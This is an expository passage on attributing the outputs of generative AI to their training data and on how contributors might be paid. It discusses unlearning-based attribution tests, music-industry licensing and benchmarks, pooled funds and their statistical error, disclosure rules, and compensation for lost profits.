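Influence methods do better than similarity in some retraining tests but not all. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn a generated picture and looked for the training pictures on which the model then did worse. To test this ranking, they removed the top 2% of the training data for each of 20 generated pictures, retrained the model and generated the picture again from the same noise. They compared the changes with those caused by removing random data and reported an AUC, where 0.5 means the top-ranked pictures mattered no more than random ones.

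On CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues' method scored 0.90, the best earlier influence method 0.79 and a similarity search 0.66. On photographs with captions, the scores were 0.76, 0.72 and 0.72. They also found that, for almost every pair of methods, the lists of the most influential pictures overlapped by no more than 35%. Switching methods would therefore change most of the names on the list of people to pay.

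Paying contributors from a shared pool avoids having to trace each output to its sources. In 2023 Adobe paid a bonus to photographers and artists whose work it had used to train its Firefly image generator. The amount depended on how many pictures they had in Adobe's stock library and how often customers had licensed them. Contributors can check both numbers, but paying by quantity encourages people to upload many similar pictures, and paying by past sales gives more to those who were already successful.

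### A million contributors and one fund

Suppose a developer sets aside $10 million a year for a million people who contributed equally. Each should get $10. The developer estimates each person's share from the model's outputs, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $50.

About 42% of the estimates will be negative. The positive estimates add up to about $25 million, so the developer scales them down to fit the fund. Someone with an estimate of $110 receives about $43, while the developer pays nothing to the roughly 420,000 people with negative estimates, who contributed just as much.

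In reality, contributions differ, so equal payments would be wrong as well. Suppose the true shares vary around $10 with a standard deviation of $20. The best simple compromise moves each payment only part of the way from the average towards the estimate:

$$\text{payment} = 10 + \frac{20^2}{20^2+50^2}\,(\text{estimate}-10)$$

The fraction is about 0.14. The typical error is $50 if the developer pays the raw estimates, $20 if everyone gets the same amount and $18.60 with the compromise. Measuring influence has therefore reduced the error by only $1.40 per person compared with equal payment, and the measurement may well have cost more than that.

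Estimates are more accurate for groups. The shares of 10,000 people add up to about $100,000. If the errors in the individual estimates are independent, the error in the total is only about $5,000, or 5%. A collecting society could receive a fairly accurate payment for its members, even when the estimates for individual members are too inaccurate to use, and then divide the money by its own rules. Averaging over more outputs also reduces random errors.

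Neither kind of averaging helps with systematic errors. If the method overvalues each loud recording by $5, a group of 10,000 people who each made one will get $50,000 too much, however many outputs the developer analyses.

### What the music business is trying

Music has gone further with attribution than most fields, partly because it already has organizations that collect small payments and pass them on. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a royalty system modelled on YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted material in uploaded videos. The proposed system would divide the value of an AI-generated track among the training tracks that influenced it. In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM introduced a licence for AI music companies that requires them to use outside attribution technology.

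People are interested in attribution mainly because of money. Venable (2026), a law firm, cites a projection by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, that 24% of music creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028. Venable adds that such figures aren't definitive forecasts, and asks whether attribution can become reliable enough to trust.

According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, the industry uses "attribution" to mean influence, not resemblance. Earlier research often relied on resemblance. For example, *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) compared recordings by converting them into lists of numbers. More recently, *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* applied unlearning to a text-to-music model, a method that requires access to the model itself.

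*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) points out that a few training tracks often score as the most influential for almost every output of a music model. If royalties were based on these scores, the owners of those tracks would collect part of almost every payment. The paper separates each score into the track's influence on the model in general, on a group of similar outputs and on one specific output. The first two kinds of influence were substantial for every model and method tested. A track that influenced the model in general might deserve a payment, but it makes little sense to calculate that payment again for every song.

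Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, developed checks that flag attribution methods that return nearly the same tracks for every output. For a model that generates written musical notes, the checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did. The paper also divides influence into musical aspects, which could help separate protected expression from a common style.

Some companies claim to calculate exact shares. ProRata, whose search engine answers questions using licensed articles, said in 2024 that it could calculate each article's contribution to an answer and would share half its revenue accordingly. A search engine can at least log the articles it retrieves. Assigning a source a percentage of what a model learned in training requires much stronger evidence, because redundant sources have no single correct share. A company that reports 2.1% should be able to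 say whether it means a leave-one-out effect, a Shapley value or a degree of resemblance, and how the figure compared with results from retraining.

Independent tests of attribution methods have only begun. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned three text-to-music models on selected tracks, so they knew which tracks an attribution method should find. Methods without access to the model's internals gave results that varied widely with the prompts and the amount of data. The benchmark establishes only that a track was in the training data, and a particular output may have used little of that track.

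In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, the musicologist McBrearty (2026) calls such payments "nonsensical" from a copyright standpoint, because a high influence score could come from a drum pattern or a style that nobody owns. He allows that this may not matter, since companies can agree by contract to pay for things that copyright doesn't protect, as long as nobody mistakes the payment for proof of infringement or for permission to copy.

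### What only records can settle

A record made before training can show which works the developer had, where each copy came from, what licence covered it and whom to pay. Completion and membership tests on the finished model can't recover most of this.

The record of sources has to begin before the developer cleans the data. Suppose a developer collects forty web pages that give the lighthouse's date, deletes thirty-nine as duplicates and trains on the last one. If the developer lists only the final training files, it can credit just one publisher, perhaps chosen by chance. It needs a record of everything it collected to credit all forty.

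*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes another kind of record, a log of the music a system uses as input while generating a particular track. This works well when a user supplies a recording for the system to imitate, but it doesn't cover what the model learned earlier. The paper also notes that if developers disclosed which works they trained on, people could consider payment for that use separately from any influence on outputs. The *Bartz* settlement worked much this way. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each eligible book, and payment depended on whether the book was on a list of pirated files, not on how much the model had learned from it.

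Current disclosure rules require less than this. The AI Act requires developers to summarize their training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 template for these summaries, developers have to name only the top 10% of the websites they collected from, ranked by amount of content, and smaller companies may name fewer. A magazine with a large archive may be able to find itself in the summary, but someone with a small personal website probably won't.

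California's AB 412 would go further. The state Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but it did not become law that year. It would require developers to document the copyrighted works they used and to answer owners who ask about their works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers can't compile such a list. Copyright applies automatically to nearly everything people write, and developers have no complete register to check billions of web pages against. This objection is strong against a list of works and their owners, but weaker against a list of the files and web addresses a developer collected, because the developer's own software can log those and owners could then search the list.

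### Paying for lost profits

The economist Joshua Gans has proposed compensating copyright owners for the profits they lose to AI, without tracing each work. Suppose a library of background music earned $10 million a year before AI generators appeared and earns $7 million now, and that $1 million of the drop has other causes. The library's loss from AI is $2 million a year, whichever of its tracks the generators learned from.

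Losses are also hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on what the library would have earned without AI. But sales records exist, and the estimate can cover a whole catalogue or profession, where random errors tend to cancel out. The approach resembles the market dilution theory from *Kadrey*, except that it would determine the size of a payment instead of whether training was lawful.

Compensating people for lost profits would pay different people than a scheme based on influence. A composer of background music might receive a large sum even if the models had learned little from their work. Volunteers who wrote encyclopedia articles or answered questions on forums would get nothing, because they had no profits to lose, even though a language model may have learned a great deal from them.
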